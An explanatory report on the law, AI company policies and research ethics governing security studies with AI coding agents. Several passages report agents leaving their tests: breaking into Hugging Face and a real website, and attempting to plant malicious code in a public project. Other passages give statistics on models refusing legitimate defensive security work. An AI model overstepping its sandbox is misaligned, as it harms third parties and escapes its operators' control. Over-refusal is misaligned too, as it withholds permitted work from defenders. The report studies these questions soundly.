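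The researchers, the provider and the data center involved in a test may be in different countries. NextJenSecurity's *Accepted Practices for Good-Faith Security Research* (2026) recommends checking the law where the researcher is and where the company that owns or makes the tested system is headquartered.

### Touching a third party's server or traffic

The least intrusive test of a stranger's SSH server is a scan, in which a program connects, records which encryption methods the server offers, and disconnects without trying to log in. The researchers who discovered the Terrapin attack scanned the internet this way to count vulnerable servers.

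The law on scans varies by country, and lawmakers generally didn't have harmless research scans in mind when they wrote it. *Navigating the Ethics of Internet Measurement* (2025), an interview study in the EU, found that some researchers didn't know the legal implications of their scans and others left the responsibility to the companies that supplied their data. NextJenSecurity recommends that scanners identify themselves, explain their purpose on a web page, and let owners opt out. These practices can show good faith, but they aren't permission to scan.

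Logging in is legally much riskier than scanning, even if the password is easy to find. In 2024, a German court fined a programmer €3,000 for using a password he had found in readable form in a company's software. The password opened a database containing information on about 700,000 people. He had been looking into a customer's technical problem, and the company fixed the weakness after learning of it. An AI agent that finds a hard-coded password in a public program and tries it on the real server would create the same legal problem for the person running it.

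Some companies invite outsiders to test their systems and promise not to sue those who follow the rules. Without such an invitation, researchers have to rely on prosecutors choosing not to charge them or on a legal exception, and both vary considerably between countries.

#### The US prosecution policy

In May 2022, the US Justice Department told federal prosecutors to decline CFAA cases against people who intended to do good-faith security research and did so. Under the department's definition, which NextJenSecurity reproduces, the researcher accesses a computer solely to test, investigate or correct a security flaw, designs the work to avoid harming individuals or the public, and uses the results mainly to make such systems or their users safer. Looking for flaws to extort the owner doesn't qualify.

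The policy doesn't change what the CFAA prohibits. Courts don't have to follow it, defendants can't enforce it, and a later administration can withdraw it. It also doesn't stop the system's owner from suing or a state from prosecuting under its own law. California's computer-access law, for example, allows both prosecution and private suits.

Using an AI agent could make the definition harder to meet. A person who runs an agent against strangers' servers without limits or a way to stop it would struggle to show that they designed the test to avoid harm, even if they intended to report every flaw.

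#### Britain's unfinished reform

Britain has no special defense for good-faith research, although lawmakers have discussed one for years. In a committee debate in February, the opposition proposed a review of whether one is needed (TheyWorkForYou, *New Clause 18*, 2026).

In May, the government announced that its National Security Bill would update the CMA. The CyberUp Campaign's *Campaign welcomes King’s Speech commitment to update the Computer Misuse Act* quotes official notes that promise to help security professionals protect computer systems. The details have been less welcome. The Record's *UK plans for cybercrime law reform would protect almost no one*, based on people whom the government had briefed, reports four restrictions:

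- The defense would cover only scans of systems connected to the internet.
- Researchers would have to stop as soon as they identified a vulnerability, so they couldn't confirm that it was real.
- Only British nationals with a particular professional accreditation would qualify. About 300 people hold it, or 0.4% of the industry's highly skilled workforce.
- Accredited researchers would have to do the tests themselves and couldn't direct others to do them.

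The government told The Record that it was still refining the proposal. On 3 December, *UK moves forward on ransomware ban, waters down reporting requirements* (Martin, 2026) still described the bill as "forthcoming". For now, the 1990 law applies unchanged.

The reported version would offer little to people who study AI agents, even if Parliament passed it. An agent that tried to enter an SSH server would go beyond scanning, and nobody has explained whether a test run by an agent counts as one the researcher did personally. Sabeen Malik of the security company Rapid7, quoted by Computer Weekly, says the CMA was never designed for automated research at machine speed.

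#### Protection in some EU countries

The EU's Cyber Resilience Act, a 2024 law on the security of digital products, urges member states to address researchers' exposure to criminal liability. NextJenSecurity lists Belgium, Malta, the Netherlands and Portugal as countries that have created protections for them.

Portugal changed its cybercrime law in December 2025. The law no longer punishes some acts that would otherwise count as illegal access or interception, if the person acts only to find vulnerabilities and improve security by reporting them. The researcher must not have created the flaw and must not seek money beyond normal pay for the work. The test may do only what is necessary to find the flaw, and must not damage data or interrupt a service. Phishing, password theft and attacks that overload a system remain forbidden. The researcher must report the flaw promptly to the owner and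 to the authorities and, within ten days of the repair, delete any data obtained.

This goes further than the US policy because it is part of criminal law. But the ban on password theft excludes some methods an agent might use against SSH, and a researcher who can't control the agent can't guarantee that it will meet the other conditions.

Industry representatives told The Record that some countries, including Germany, have less restrictive laws than Britain. German researchers are still asking for change, and Petersen and colleagues published a call for reform in August 2026.

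#### Traffic in transit and messages at rest

Recovering a key doesn't give anyone the right to read the messages it protects. In the US, the Wiretap Act bans intercepting the contents of other people's communications in transit, and the Stored Communications Act bans breaking into a communications service to obtain stored messages. Federal law usually allows interception if one participant consents, but California and some other states require everyone's consent for confidential conversations.

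Britain's Investigatory Powers Act 2016 bans interception without lawful authority, with an exception for people who control a private network. The EU directive requires member states to punish anyone who intentionally and without right intercepts non-public transmissions.

The simplest lawful way to test attacks on SSH is to run both computers and the network between them. Researchers can then delete packets, as in the Terrapin attack, or record a session and try to decrypt it later. Attempting Terrapin on a stranger's connection would interfere with the traffic as well as intercept it. US law is less settled on copying encrypted traffic without decrypting it, because the Wiretap Act defines interception as acquiring a message's contents.

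*Every Keystroke You Make* (2025) shows how researchers can study interception without intercepting anyone's communications. The study examined websites whose scripts may record what visitors type. The researchers captured only keystrokes produced by an automated browser, so no real visitor's text could enter their data.

### Who is liable when an agent exceeds its instructions?

The most relevant US ruling on AI agents comes from Amazon's lawsuit against Perplexity, an AI company. Perplexity makes a web browser with an assistant that can search Amazon for products on a user's behalf. The browser runs on the user's computer, and the assistant sends screenshots to Perplexity's servers, which send back instructions for navigating the site. Amazon had told Perplexity to keep the assistant off its site before suing in November 2025. A trial court temporarily barred the assistant from the site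 in March 2026, but the Ninth Circuit reversed that order on 4 August.

The CFAA applies to "whoever" accesses a computer, and the judges concluded that this means a person or an organization. They described the assistant as a tool, and Perplexity's servers never communicated directly with Amazon's. The judges therefore found that the user had accessed Amazon through the assistant and that Perplexity had not accessed Amazon.

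McCarthy (2026), in *Ninth Circuit Lifts Restrictions on Agentic AI Accessing Amazon*, welcomes the decision but emphasizes that it is narrow. The judges said they were not creating a legal regime for agents, and left open whether Perplexity could be liable on other grounds, such as a civil claim for harm. The law firm ZwillGen adds that the judges didn't rule out that a developer could control an agent so closely that the developer is the one accessing the computer. The judges were also reviewing a temporary order at the start of a lawsuit, not a final judgment.

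The ruling may increase the risk for users. In comments on McCarthy's article, the law professor Eric Goldman asks whether Amazon could now sue the people who use the assistant. By the same reasoning, a researcher who sends an agent to attack a particular server is the one accessing it. If the owner hasn't given permission, the researcher can't avoid liability by pointing out that the agent typed the commands.

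It is less clear who committed an offense when an agent leaves its test on its own. The shoppers wanted the assistant to visit Amazon, but nobody is known to have told OpenAI's agents to enter Hugging Face. The CFAA's main provision requires intentional access, and the CMA requires knowledge that the access is unauthorized. If the agent isn't a legal person and no human intended the intrusion, nobody may have committed the basic offense.

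A prosecutor could argue that the people in charge knew an intrusion was practically certain and went ahead. That argument is stronger if they had a warning. OpenAI's staff, for example, had noticed forbidden internet access in May, two months before the break-in at Hugging Face. But being aware of a risk is not the same as intending the result, and no court is publicly known to have decided a case like this.

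Civil liability doesn't always require intent. A victim could sue for negligence, a failure to take reasonable care. They would have to show that the operator owed them that care and that the failure caused a kind of harm the law compensates. The incidents of 2026 make it hard for anyone running similar tests to argue that an escape was unforeseeable. A sealed network, a working alarm and complete logs would be evidence of reasonable care.

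More than one organization may be to blame. When an OpenAI model broke into a real website during Irregular's test, Irregular had made the configuration error and OpenAI had built the model. Their contract could determine who ultimately pays, but it couldn't take away the website owner's right to sue either company.

### What the state AI laws mean for researchers

US states have begun to regulate the companies that develop the most capable models. In August 2026, disclose.io reviewed ten bills in seven states, four of which had become law in California, Connecticut, Illinois and New York. They require large developers to assess and reduce catastrophic risks, including certain cyberattacks, and to publish safety frameworks. None of the ten creates an offense for researchers or a safe harbor for authorized testing with an AI model.

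The thresholds are far above the harm a normal study could cause. California's law and those modeled on it concern incidents with more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage. Michigan's bill raises the casualty threshold to 100, but covers any cyberattack that a model conducts or assists.

disclose.io expects an indirect effect. A developer with a legal duty to reduce the risk of cyberattacks has one more reason to refuse requests that look like hacking, and usually can't tell whether the user has permission to test the target. disclose.io acknowledges that this is an inference. The filters also existed before most of these laws. When Hugging Face investigated the July break-in, commercial models blocked its requests, so it used a model with downloadable weights on its own machines.

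Connecticut's law has the most helpful wording for researchers. It defines a cyberattack as access without authorization, or beyond what was authorized, that impairs data or a system, so an authorized test falls outside the definition. California's wording covers attacks by a model without meaningful human oversight, which could describe an agent carrying out an authorized test. Only the casualty and damage thresholds exclude such a test.

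Congress could override these laws. The FRONTIER Act, a bill introduced in July 2026, would stop states from imposing new duties on AI developers in the areas it covers. It doesn't protect security research either.

### What deters researchers

Legal uncertainty affects research even when nobody goes to court. For *Sticking their heads out above the parapets*, Park and Thomas (2026) interviewed 36 researchers in Britain and the US about 130 projects and incidents. They also interviewed eight professionals, such as lawyers, who had together supported thousands of researchers.

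*The Legal Risks That Chill Good-Faith Security Research* (Pisaniello, Park and Thomas, 2026) reports that some of the researchers had abandoned projects or avoided whole subjects. Others had kept vulnerabilities secret because they feared the consequences of reporting them. A stranger offered one of them a large sum for a collection of undisclosed vulnerabilities. The researcher refused, but the offer shows how a law against hacking can leave dangerous knowledge in private hands, where criminals may try to buy or steal it.

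The study can't show how common these reactions are, because Park and Thomas chose people who had experienced legal risk. Researchers who never had trouble would probably describe their work differently. The interviews are better evidence of how the deterrence works. A researcher can lose time, money and sleep over a company's threat even if its legal basis is weak and no lawsuit follows. Several lawyers' clients found that a reply from a lawyer was enough to end the matter.

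Employer support was also less reliable than some had expected. Participants warned that a university's lawyers represent the university, not the researcher, and those who had worked in both academia and industry generally felt better protected in industry.

The participants mentioned contract law more often than any hacking law, because the terms of service of the systems they study often restrict testing or publishing the results. The CFAA came second, followed by the DMCA, defamation, the CMA and fraud. Fraud is a concern when researchers open accounts under invented identities, and defamation is a concern when a company disputes their findings.

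## What do AI companies let researchers test?

Researchers who attack their own SSH server break no hacking law, but they may breach the terms of the company whose AI model carries out the attack. The model may also refuse, a filter may block the request, or the company may close the account. Anthropic's *Usage Policy* acknowledges that a block is not proof of wrongdoing. A company may also prohibit a request that its model answers.

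### What the usage policies allow

Anthropic (2025) added a section on hacking to its policy in September 2025. The current version dates from 12 November 2026, according to the policy tracker ConductAtlas. Without the system owner's authorization, users may not look for or exploit vulnerabilities, get past a login, or build tools that intercept communications. They also may not create malicious code. But the section exempts lawful security research, testing and tool development on systems they own or have permission to test. The policy's limits are therefore nearly the same as those of computer-crime law.

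OpenAI's *Usage policies* (2026), in force since 20 November, are shorter and less clear. They ban the "destruction, compromise, or breach of another's system or property" and "unsolicited safety testing". They don't define the second term, which could mean testing a stranger's system without an invitation or testing OpenAI's own models for dangerous behavior. In a passage about training other models, OpenAI expressly permits research, model evaluation and benchmarking, so an ordinary study of coding agents is probably allowed.

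Google's *Generative AI-Prohibited Use Policy* (2024) bans content that facilitates malware or interferes with other people's services. It doesn't mention security testing or an owner's consent. Google may make exceptions for scientific or educational work, but researchers can't count on getting one.

The table gives the most natural reading of the three policies:

| Study | Anthropic | OpenAI | Google |
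|---|---|---|---|
| Do coding agents write insecure code? | Allowed | Probably allowed as evaluation | Not mentioned, and flawed code isn't normally malware |
| Can an agent get into the researchers' own SSH server? | Allowed with the owner's authorization | Not banned, since the server isn't "another's" | Unclear, since an attack program could count as malware |
| Can an agent break AES in a sandbox? | Allowed on the researchers' own systems | Not mentioned | Not mentioned |

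All three companies forbid users from bypassing their safeguards, for example with a jailbreak, a prompt written to get answers that the developer has tried to prevent. Anthropic allows jailbreaks only with prior authorization. It also forbids people from opening a second account to get around a ban.

Anthropic also forbids customers to train any AI model on Claude's output without permission, including insecure programs collected for a study. OpenAI forbids using its models' output to train models meant to replace its own. A researcher would therefore need Anthropic's permission to repeat Betley and colleagues' emergent-misalignment experiment with insecure code written by Claude.

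Anthropic holds users responsible for what their agents do through tools and connected systems, so a researcher could lose their account if an agent leaves its sandbox. The company may warn users, slow or limit their service, or suspend or end their access. OpenAI can also withdraw access, and it lets users appeal.

### How often models and filters block security work

Besides training models to decline dangerous requests, companies run classifiers, which are smaller AI systems that watch a conversation and stop it if it looks harmful. For Claude Fable 5, Anthropic sorts cybersecurity requests into four categories, from benign to prohibited. The three kinds of study fare differently:

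- Secure coding is benign, so a study of ordinary programming tasks should seldom meet a block.
- Penetration testing (authorized attempts to break into a system), password attacks and writing attack programs are high-risk. Anthropic intends to block them even though security professionals do such work every day.
- Testing cryptographic protocols such as TLS for research is low-risk. Anthropic expects to allow many of these requests but still blocks a large fraction. It doesn't list attacks on a cipher such as AES.

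Anthropic blocks some harmless requests on purpose. Its *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains that a request has to look clearly safe to get through, and that the company made this safety margin much larger for Fable 5 than for earlier models. A classifier added in July flags routine coding and debugging more often. When it blocks a request, Claude Opus 4.8 answers instead. The user gets a notice, but an automated test that ignored it would record Opus 4.8's answers as Fable 5's.

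*Defensive Refusal Bias* (Campbell, Kale and colleagues, 2026) has the largest count of refusals. It covers 2,390 legitimate requests from a US competition in which students defend computer networks against professional attackers. Models refused 12.2% of the requests, counting vague answers that avoided useful detail as refusals. Claude 3.5 Sonnet refused 19.5%, GPT-4o 10.2% and Llama-3.3-70B 6.6%. The refusal rate reached 43.8% for system hardening, which means closing off ways into a computer, and was zero for log analysis.

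Models refused 21.8% of students' requests that mentioned the competition, the defending team or some other sign of authorization, but only 11.6% of the rest. Campbell and colleagues suspect that training has made models more likely to refuse requests with such claims because attackers make them too. The two groups of requests also differed in other ways, so the researchers reworded refused requests to leave out the authorization, and the refusal rate fell to 13.7%. But if they retried only refused requests, as their description suggests, some of the drop could be chance, because a model may answer a request it refused the first time, and answered requests weren't retried to see if any would be refused.

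These models date from 2024, and results for later ones vary widely:

- *Are Frontier LLMs Ready for Cybersecurity?* (2026) reports that GPT-5.4 refused legitimate security work in two or three of five runs, far too few for a reliable rate.
- *ExploitGym* (2026), the benchmark behind the Hugging Face break-in, records 36 refusals by GPT-5.4. That is about 4% of its 898 tasks, even though the researchers had vetted access that relaxed the companies' filters.
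- *How Reliable Are AI Attackers Against a Fixed Vulnerable Target?* (2026) found no lasting refusals in 400 penetration tests with four models, one of them the small and by then old GPT-4o-mini. If a model refused at the start, the test program reminded it once that the work was authorized. The result therefore doesn't show how often models refused at first.

Different settings may explain why the last result seems to contradict the finding that claims of authorization backfire. Campbell and colleagues studied single questions from students under time pressure, whereas the 400 tests described a professional assignment throughout, so no single refusal rate applies to security work in general.

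Blocks also distort measurements of what models can do. In *Permission Denied* (2026), a test of coding agents, companies' safeguards ended 73 trials, most often through a cybersecurity block on Claude Opus 5. The benchmark scored 70 of these trials as failures, although 51 of them were on tasks known to be solvable. In *MobileCybench* (2026), however, Claude Code still triggered the vulnerability in 11 of the 66 runs where it was blocked.

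Researchers should count a refusal as a separate outcome, because recording it as a failed attack makes the model look less capable and the target more secure. They should also record the date and the exact model, because safeguards change. *Agentic Security* (Noumi, Nowshin and colleagues, 2026) describes a project in which a company's new classifier stopped authorized tests partway through.

### Vetted access for security researchers

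Anthropic and OpenAI relax their safeguards for people whose identity and work they have checked. Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* (2026) has had three tiers since October. OpenAI's program, now called Daybreak, has two. It began in February as Trusted Access for Cyber, with automated identity checks, according to PYMNTS's *OpenAI Expands Cybersecurity Program Before Deploying New Models*. Google's usage policy doesn't mention such a program.

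| Tier | Who can apply | What it is for |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, Defense Access | Individuals and organizations | Analyzing malware, responding to attacks, confirming vulnerabilities |
| Anthropic, Red Team Access | Organizations | Authorized penetration tests, writing attack programs |
| Anthropic, Specialized Access | Organizations | Authorized attacks on critical infrastructure, research on the most severe techniques |
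| OpenAI, Daybreak Blue | Individuals and organizations | Reviewing code, analyzing malware, checking vulnerabilities and fixes |
| OpenAI, Daybreak Red | Organizations | Advanced authorized assessments, controlled vulnerability research |

An individual who applies to Anthropic shows a government photo ID and describes the planned work. An organization gives its legal name, address and registration number, and confirms that it protects its accounts. For Red Team Access, an organization also needs background checks, devices it controls, and evidence of experience, such as security certifications or published research. Anthropic reviews applications for Specialized Access together with the US government. It aims to decide on Defense Access in two days and on Red Team Access in two weeks, though high demand has slowed Red Team Access decisions.

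Anthropic bars denial-of-service attacks, mass destruction of data, physical damage, extortion and election interference in every tier, even for approved users. OpenAI permits work only on systems that the user owns or has explicit permission to test. Both companies warn that approved users may still have requests blocked.

Approval also doesn't cover every model. Anthropic's program applies to recent Mythos, Opus and Sonnet models, but not to Fable. Daybreak Blue reduces refusals on GPT-6 Sol, but the newer GPT-6.2 models and the special cyber models require Daybreak Red. GPT-6 Cyber needs a further approval. Daybreak is off by default, so researchers who forget to switch it on will measure the ordinary safeguards.

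The private-server study described earlier is a penetration test, which falls under Red Team Access and probably Daybreak Red. Independent researchers can't apply for either. A university can apply as an organization, but Anthropic's evidence requirements describe in-house attack teams, testing firms and government teams. A small academic group that studies AI agents doesn't clearly fit any of these categories.

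Anthropic requires participants in its vetted access program to let it retain their data, with some exceptions for organizations. Under its contract for companies, OpenAI can suspend access at its sole discretion and without a refund. A customer that breaks the terms of OpenAI's vetted access program must cover other people's resulting claims against OpenAI, with no cap on the amount. A university's legal review of that clause may take longer than OpenAI's review of the application.

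### The HackerOne safe harbor

Vetted access changes what a model will do for a researcher, while a safe harbor limits the action a company may take against the researcher afterward. HackerOne, which runs programs for organizations that invite outsiders to report flaws, introduced a safe harbor for AI research in January 2026.

The idea of a safe harbor for independent AI evaluation goes back to an open letter of March 2024, in which more than 350 researchers and advocates asked for one. *A Safe Harbor for AI Researchers* (Klyman, Kapoor and Longpre, 2024) argues that researchers who looked for flaws in ordinary software could often rely on companies' promises not to sue, but those who tested the safety of AI models had few such protections, and AI companies' terms banned much of their work. Researchers with connections to the companies could still get access, while others risked losing their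 accounts. Some companies liked the proposal, but several indicated that they wouldn't change their policies until the government made them. HackerOne lists the article among the recommendations its safe harbor follows.

SiliconANGLE's *HackerOne launches Good Faith AI Research Safe Harbor* (2026) reports that organizations adopting the safe harbor promise to treat good-faith AI research as authorized, refrain from legal action, grant limited exemptions from restrictive terms of service, and support researchers if third parties pursue claims over authorized work. HackerOne adds that an adopter can't withdraw the protection retroactively or decide alone what counts as good faith.

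The safe harbor covers only AI systems that the adopter owns or controls. If a researcher tests a company's coding agent under these rules and the agent breaks into a stranger's SSH server, the company's promise not to sue doesn't bind the server's owner or a prosecutor. The US Justice Department's policy on good-faith research doesn't fully solve this problem. HackerOne's Ilona Cohen, quoted in CyberScoop's *HackerOne rolls out industry framework to support ‘good faith’ AI research*, says the policy doesn't necessarily apply to all AI research.

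It is hard to tell how many organizations have adopted the AI version of HackerOne's safe harbor. HackerOne names Britain's Ministry of Defence, General Motors, John Deere and the US Postal Service as providers of safe harbor in general, but names no adopter of the AI version. New HackerOne programs get the safe harbor for ordinary software by default, but organizations have to opt in to the AI version. Adopters display a badge on their program page, so researchers can check before they start.

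Anthropic uses HackerOne to collect reports of jailbreaks in Fable 5, but that doesn't mean it has adopted the safe harbor. CyberScoop says Anthropic and OpenAI keep tighter control over outside research. Anthropic asks researchers to coordinate with it before publishing and to do no more than is needed to prove a flaw. OpenAI selects the members of its testing network and commissions their work, in some cases for only five to ten hours a year.

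### The tighter limits of late 2026

On 5 December, after discovering weaknesses in cryptography already in use, Anthropic and OpenAI announced more safeguards to keep their models from helping to develop new attacks on widely used cryptography. The safeguards cover commercial and internal models. The companies haven't said how the safeguards will work or whether vetted researchers will get an exception.

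Filters could hinder the AES question more than the other two research questions, because they may not distinguish an attack on four rounds from one on all ten. The seven-round attack that Claude found in July was itself a new attack on a version of a widely used cipher. In the same statement, the companies defend this kind of research, arguing that cryptographic systems become trusted by surviving repeated attempts to break them.

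Moonshot took a different approach in October with Kimi K3.1 Pro, an open-weight model, which anyone can download and run. A filter on a company's servers doesn't cover downloaded copies, so Moonshot tried to limit what the model learned. AsiaOne's *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model* (2026) reports that the company removed cyber-related material from the training data and practice tasks but kept general coding skills. Maier's *Kimi K3.1 Pro* (2026) describes the company's account of this as unusually frank for a product launch.

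On Moonshot's own test of finding and exploiting vulnerabilities, the model scored 81.0%, compared with 90.5% for a similar version without these measures, so the failure rate doubled from 9.5% to 19%. But the previous model scored only 33%, according to *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (Constantin, 2026). Hacking ability rose steeply even without the special training material, probably because much of it comes from general programming skill. People who have the model's files can also train it further and may restore some of what Moonshot left out.

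#### Do such limits help more than they hinder?

The best argument for limits on hosted models is that they are still more capable than open-weight ones. In tests by AISI and its US counterpart CAISI, the open-weight Kimi K3, the predecessor of K3.1 Pro, reached step 17 of 32 on average in The Last Ones, AISI's simulated company network. The most capable US models reached step 28.5. An attacker who can't use the US models can do less, and defenders gain time to repair their systems.

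That advantage is temporary. OpenAI expects advanced hacking ability to become available worldwide and argues for equipping defenders first. Kimi K3's safeguards didn't stop it from attempting attacks in the government tests. Criminals can choose a model like that today, while an employer may require its security staff to use a hosted model that refuses their requests. Hugging Face had this problem when it investigated the July break-in.

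Limits make the most sense for attacks that would work on systems people use, where defenders can't quickly fix the weakness. A practical attack on SSH's key agreement is an example, since replacing the key agreement everywhere takes years. The case for limiting studies of insecure code and of ciphers with only a few rounds is weak. Attackers gain little from the results, so blocking the studies mostly deprives defenders of information.

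Vetted access could reconcile the two aims, but it currently serves companies better than independent researchers. Researchers who don't qualify can still run an open-weight model on an isolated network, where no company can close their account or change the filter during a study. The results would apply to that model, but would probably understate what the best hosted models can do.

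## What do ethics boards and scientific venues require?

Research can harm people even when it complies with the law and an AI company's terms. University ethics boards look for such harm before a study begins, and reviewers at scientific conferences look for it in the finished paper. Boards mainly protect people who take part in research, so they often have no authority over tests on code or ciphers.

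### What a university board reviews

In the United States, an institutional review board (IRB) must review federally funded research on human subjects. *The Menlo Report* (Dittrich, Kenneally and colleagues, 2012) quotes the federal definition of a human subject as a living person about whom a researcher obtains either data, through intervention or interaction, or identifiable private information. An experiment in which an agent attacks four-round AES therefore has no human subjects.

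Research can harm people who take no part in it, such as the users of a program whose flaw becomes public. Dittrich and colleagues therefore propose asking whether a project could harm humans, instead of whether it has human subjects. They also warn that ethics boards often lack technical expertise and may wrongly exempt a risky project.

| Study | Human subjects? | Who could be harmed |
|---|---|---|
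| An agent attacks a weakened cipher | No | Hardly anyone, if the agent is contained |
| An agent attacks current SSH software | No | Everyone who relies on it, if a new attack leaks |
| An agent writes scripts on a sealed machine | No | People who later copy the scripts |
| Developers write code with an AI assistant | Yes | The developers, and users of any code they deploy |
| Researchers analyze private code or chat logs | Yes, if the data identify people | The developers and their employers |

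Experiments like the one by Perry and colleagues, who gave programmers security tasks with and without an assistant, clearly need review. Studies of existing code are harder to classify because each saved change in a project's history normally includes a name and an email address. Boards may exempt public data, but Dittrich and colleagues caution that public data with identifying details may not qualify, and they advise researchers to ask the board. If researchers can't practicably contact everyone in a dataset, a board can waive consent and require them to remove identifying details instead.

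### The Menlo principles in a study of SSH scripts

The Menlo Report adapts the three principles that the 1979 Belmont Report set out for medical and behavioral research (respect for persons, beneficence and justice) and adds a fourth, respect for law and public interest. Suppose researchers want to know how often a coding agent skips SSH's identity check when it works for real developers. They recruit 40 developers at several companies and collect the SSH scripts the agent writes for them over a month.

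Respect for persons requires informed consent. The developers must understand what the researchers collect and what the risks are, and be free to refuse or drop out without penalty. A manager can't consent for a team. But developers may check the scripts more carefully if they know what the researchers are counting. A board can let researchers withhold such details if the risk is minimal, participants' rights don't suffer, the study would be impracticable otherwise, and participants learn the truth afterwards where appropriate. Researchers may struggle to show that this study would be impracticable otherwise, because telling the developers everything might change the results very little. Developers in the Copilot experiment by Mousavi and colleagues rarely considered security in their prompts even though they knew about the assessment.

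Beneficence means weighing harms against benefits and reducing the harms. If the agent writes a script that accepts any server without checking its identity, and a developer is about to use it at work, researchers who only observe leave the company exposed. They can instead record the agent's first version, then warn the developer before anyone runs it. The warning can't affect that measurement, but it may change how the developer uses the agent later, so the researchers should analyze each developer's first script separately. They should also remove passwords, keys and server names before storing the scripts, and decide in advance whom to notify if something goes wrong. Boards compare a study's risks with those people face anyway. Studying developers who already use the agent adds little risk, but deliberately weakening the agent would add some.

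Justice concerns who bears the burdens of research. Students and junior employees are easy to recruit and may find it hard to say no. Dittrich and colleagues advise against targeting a group for convenience, so a study meant to help professional developers should recruit professional developers.

Respect for law and public interest requires researchers to check the relevant laws and contracts, and to be open about their methods and ethical reasoning. A developer's consent doesn't cover their employer's servers, and an ethics board's waiver of consent doesn't remove liability under a law that requires consent.

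The researchers should also ask whether they need real developers. The sealed experiment with 400 scripts, described earlier, can measure how often the agent makes the mistake without exposing any company, but only a study with people can show whether developers notice the mistake and fix it.

### The flawed Linux patches

In August 2020, Qiushi Wu and Kangjie Lu of the University of Minnesota tested whether Linux kernel maintainers would notice vulnerabilities hidden in small patches. Each patch appeared to fix a minor problem but introduced a new bug. They called the patches "hypocrite commits" and sent them under false identities, without the maintainers' consent.

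IEEE S&P (2021), a leading security conference that had accepted the resulting paper, later examined five patches. Three were flawed, one turned out to be valid, and one was unrelated and sent by accident. The maintainers accepted none of the flawed patches, but not necessarily because they had noticed the bugs. The University of Minnesota's *Statement from Computer Science & Engineering confirming Linux Technical Advisory Board findings* (2021) counts only four patches in the study, one of them valid.

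All four conference reviewers had recommended the paper, and their scores put it in the top 5% of submissions. One briefly mentioned a possible ethical problem, but nobody pursued it. Objections came in November 2020, after the researchers posted the paper's abstract on Twitter. In *Ethics concerns about paper accepted for publication*, a group of security professionals and academics wrote to the conference's chairs that the experiment appeared to have used open-source developers as human subjects.

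Months after the experiment, the conference chairs asked the researchers to consult their university's institutional review board (IRB). The board found that the study was not human-subjects research, and the conference kept the paper. The program committee later concluded that the board had received too little detail about the experiment, and acknowledged that researchers should get an IRB decision before they start.

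In April 2021, the same research group sent the kernel developers five patches from a different project. The university said the patches were poor but sent in good faith. TechRadar's *Linux review board says rogue researchers did not successfully insert buggy patches* reports that Greg Kroah-Hartman, a senior kernel developer, asked the community to stop accepting the university's patches and to review all its earlier ones. The review found that none of the deliberately flawed code had reached the main kernel. It took a lot of work, and David A. Wheeler, commenting on LWN's *The TAB report on the UMN affair* (2021), points out that the final report includes thanks to 85 developers.

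Some of the university's honest contributors also came under suspicion. One announcement described commits from the university's addresses as submitted in "bad faith". The kernel developer Kees Cook (2021) agreed that the announcement should have distinguished deliberate flaws from accidental ones.

The conference's program committee then investigated the paper and decided that it violated the Menlo principles. The researchers had disregarded the autonomy of the people the study affected, and a simulated open-source project would have given equally good or better results with much less risk. The committee also found parts of the paper misleading and the evidence too weak for its main claims. Three flawed patches were too few to show much, since three rejections are compatible with a true acceptance rate as high as 63%. The researchers apologized and withdrew the paper before the committee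 could vote on retracting it.

One LWN reader did not consider the experiment a serious breach, arguing that a real attacker could have sent the same patches and that companies send their own employees fake phishing emails without asking them. Another replied that employees usually accept such monitoring as a condition of their job, and that someone senior authorizes the emails. Nobody with authority over Linux had approved the patches.

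The Linux kernel community's *Researcher Guidelines* now require explicit agreement from every developer involved in an experiment, not just a leader's approval. According to the guidelines, developers have consented to receive good-faith contributions but not intentionally flawed ones, which waste their time and put users at risk.

#### AI-written flaws in live projects

Coding agents make this kind of experiment much easier to repeat on a large scale. If an agent sent 1,000 flawed patches to open-source projects and each took half an hour to review, reviewers would lose 500 hours, even if they caught every flaw. Researchers should therefore never insert AI-written flaws into a live project without consent.

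Sending an agent's patches without checking them can also cause harm, even if nobody planted a flaw. In the benchmarks described earlier, much of the agents' working code had vulnerabilities, so researchers should review an agent's patches before asking strangers to do so. Under the kernel guidelines, contributors should explain how they found a problem, which tools they used and how they tested the fix.

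An agent may repeat the Minnesota experiment on its own. In AISI's July test, one tried to get malicious code into a public project.

A safer study would use a private copy of a project and recruit experienced maintainers who agree to review patches for it. The researchers would tell them that some patches contain flaws, but not which ones. The maintainers would probably be more alert than usual, so the study would overestimate how many flaws they catch in everyday work. It could still fairly compare AI-written flaws with human ones, because the maintainers would review both under the same conditions. Researchers can also study AI-written code already in public projects, since the kernel guidelines permit research based entirely on public sources.

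### What conferences ask of authors

IEEE S&P and USENIX Security, another leading conference, set up research ethics committees in 2022, partly in response to the Minnesota case. Each committee examines papers that reviewers flag and advises the conference's chairs, who can reject a paper on ethical grounds.

For its 2026 conference, USENIX required every paper to include an ethics appendix of up to one page. Authors had to analyze how the research might affect all stakeholders or justify another approach. They also had to attest that they believed the research and their plans for after publication were ethical. The chairs could reject a paper without review if the appendix was missing or inadequate.

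*A Guide to Stakeholder Analysis for Cybersecurity Researchers* (2025) helps authors meet this requirement. In a stakeholder analysis, researchers work out who could be affected and how, what would reduce the harm, and whether the project should go ahead. If an agent attacks a private SSH server, for example, the stakeholders include the developers of the SSH software, everyone who runs it, and the company that hosts the test. Dittrich and colleagues also count criminals as stakeholders, because researchers need to consider how criminals might use the results.

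For 2027, USENIX no longer requires the appendix but strongly encourages it. Reviewers still assess the ethics of every submission, and the conference can reject papers on ethical grounds. It expects most studies that use established methods to need little analysis.

Authors must still share their code and data or explain why they can't, and the risk of misuse is an accepted reason. The conference asks them to give reviewers confidential access to material they won't publish, if possible. A team with a working attack program could therefore have it checked without releasing it.

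IEEE S&P requires all authors to complete an ethics field in the submission form for its 2027 conference. They may write "None", preferably with an explanation. Several of its other rules matter for tests of AI agents:

- Authors who test live systems they don't own must explain how they limited harm. The rules count wasted staff time and upset or confused users as harm.
- Authors who develop a new kind of attack must discuss how others could misuse it.
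- Authors who use or study generative AI must explain why in a separate field. Breaking the AI rules can lead to rejection without further review.

Papers that reveal vulnerabilities must also follow the conference's disclosure rules. Another conference, CCS, stated in its 2026 template that ethics board approval is neither strictly necessary nor always sufficient to show that research is ethical.

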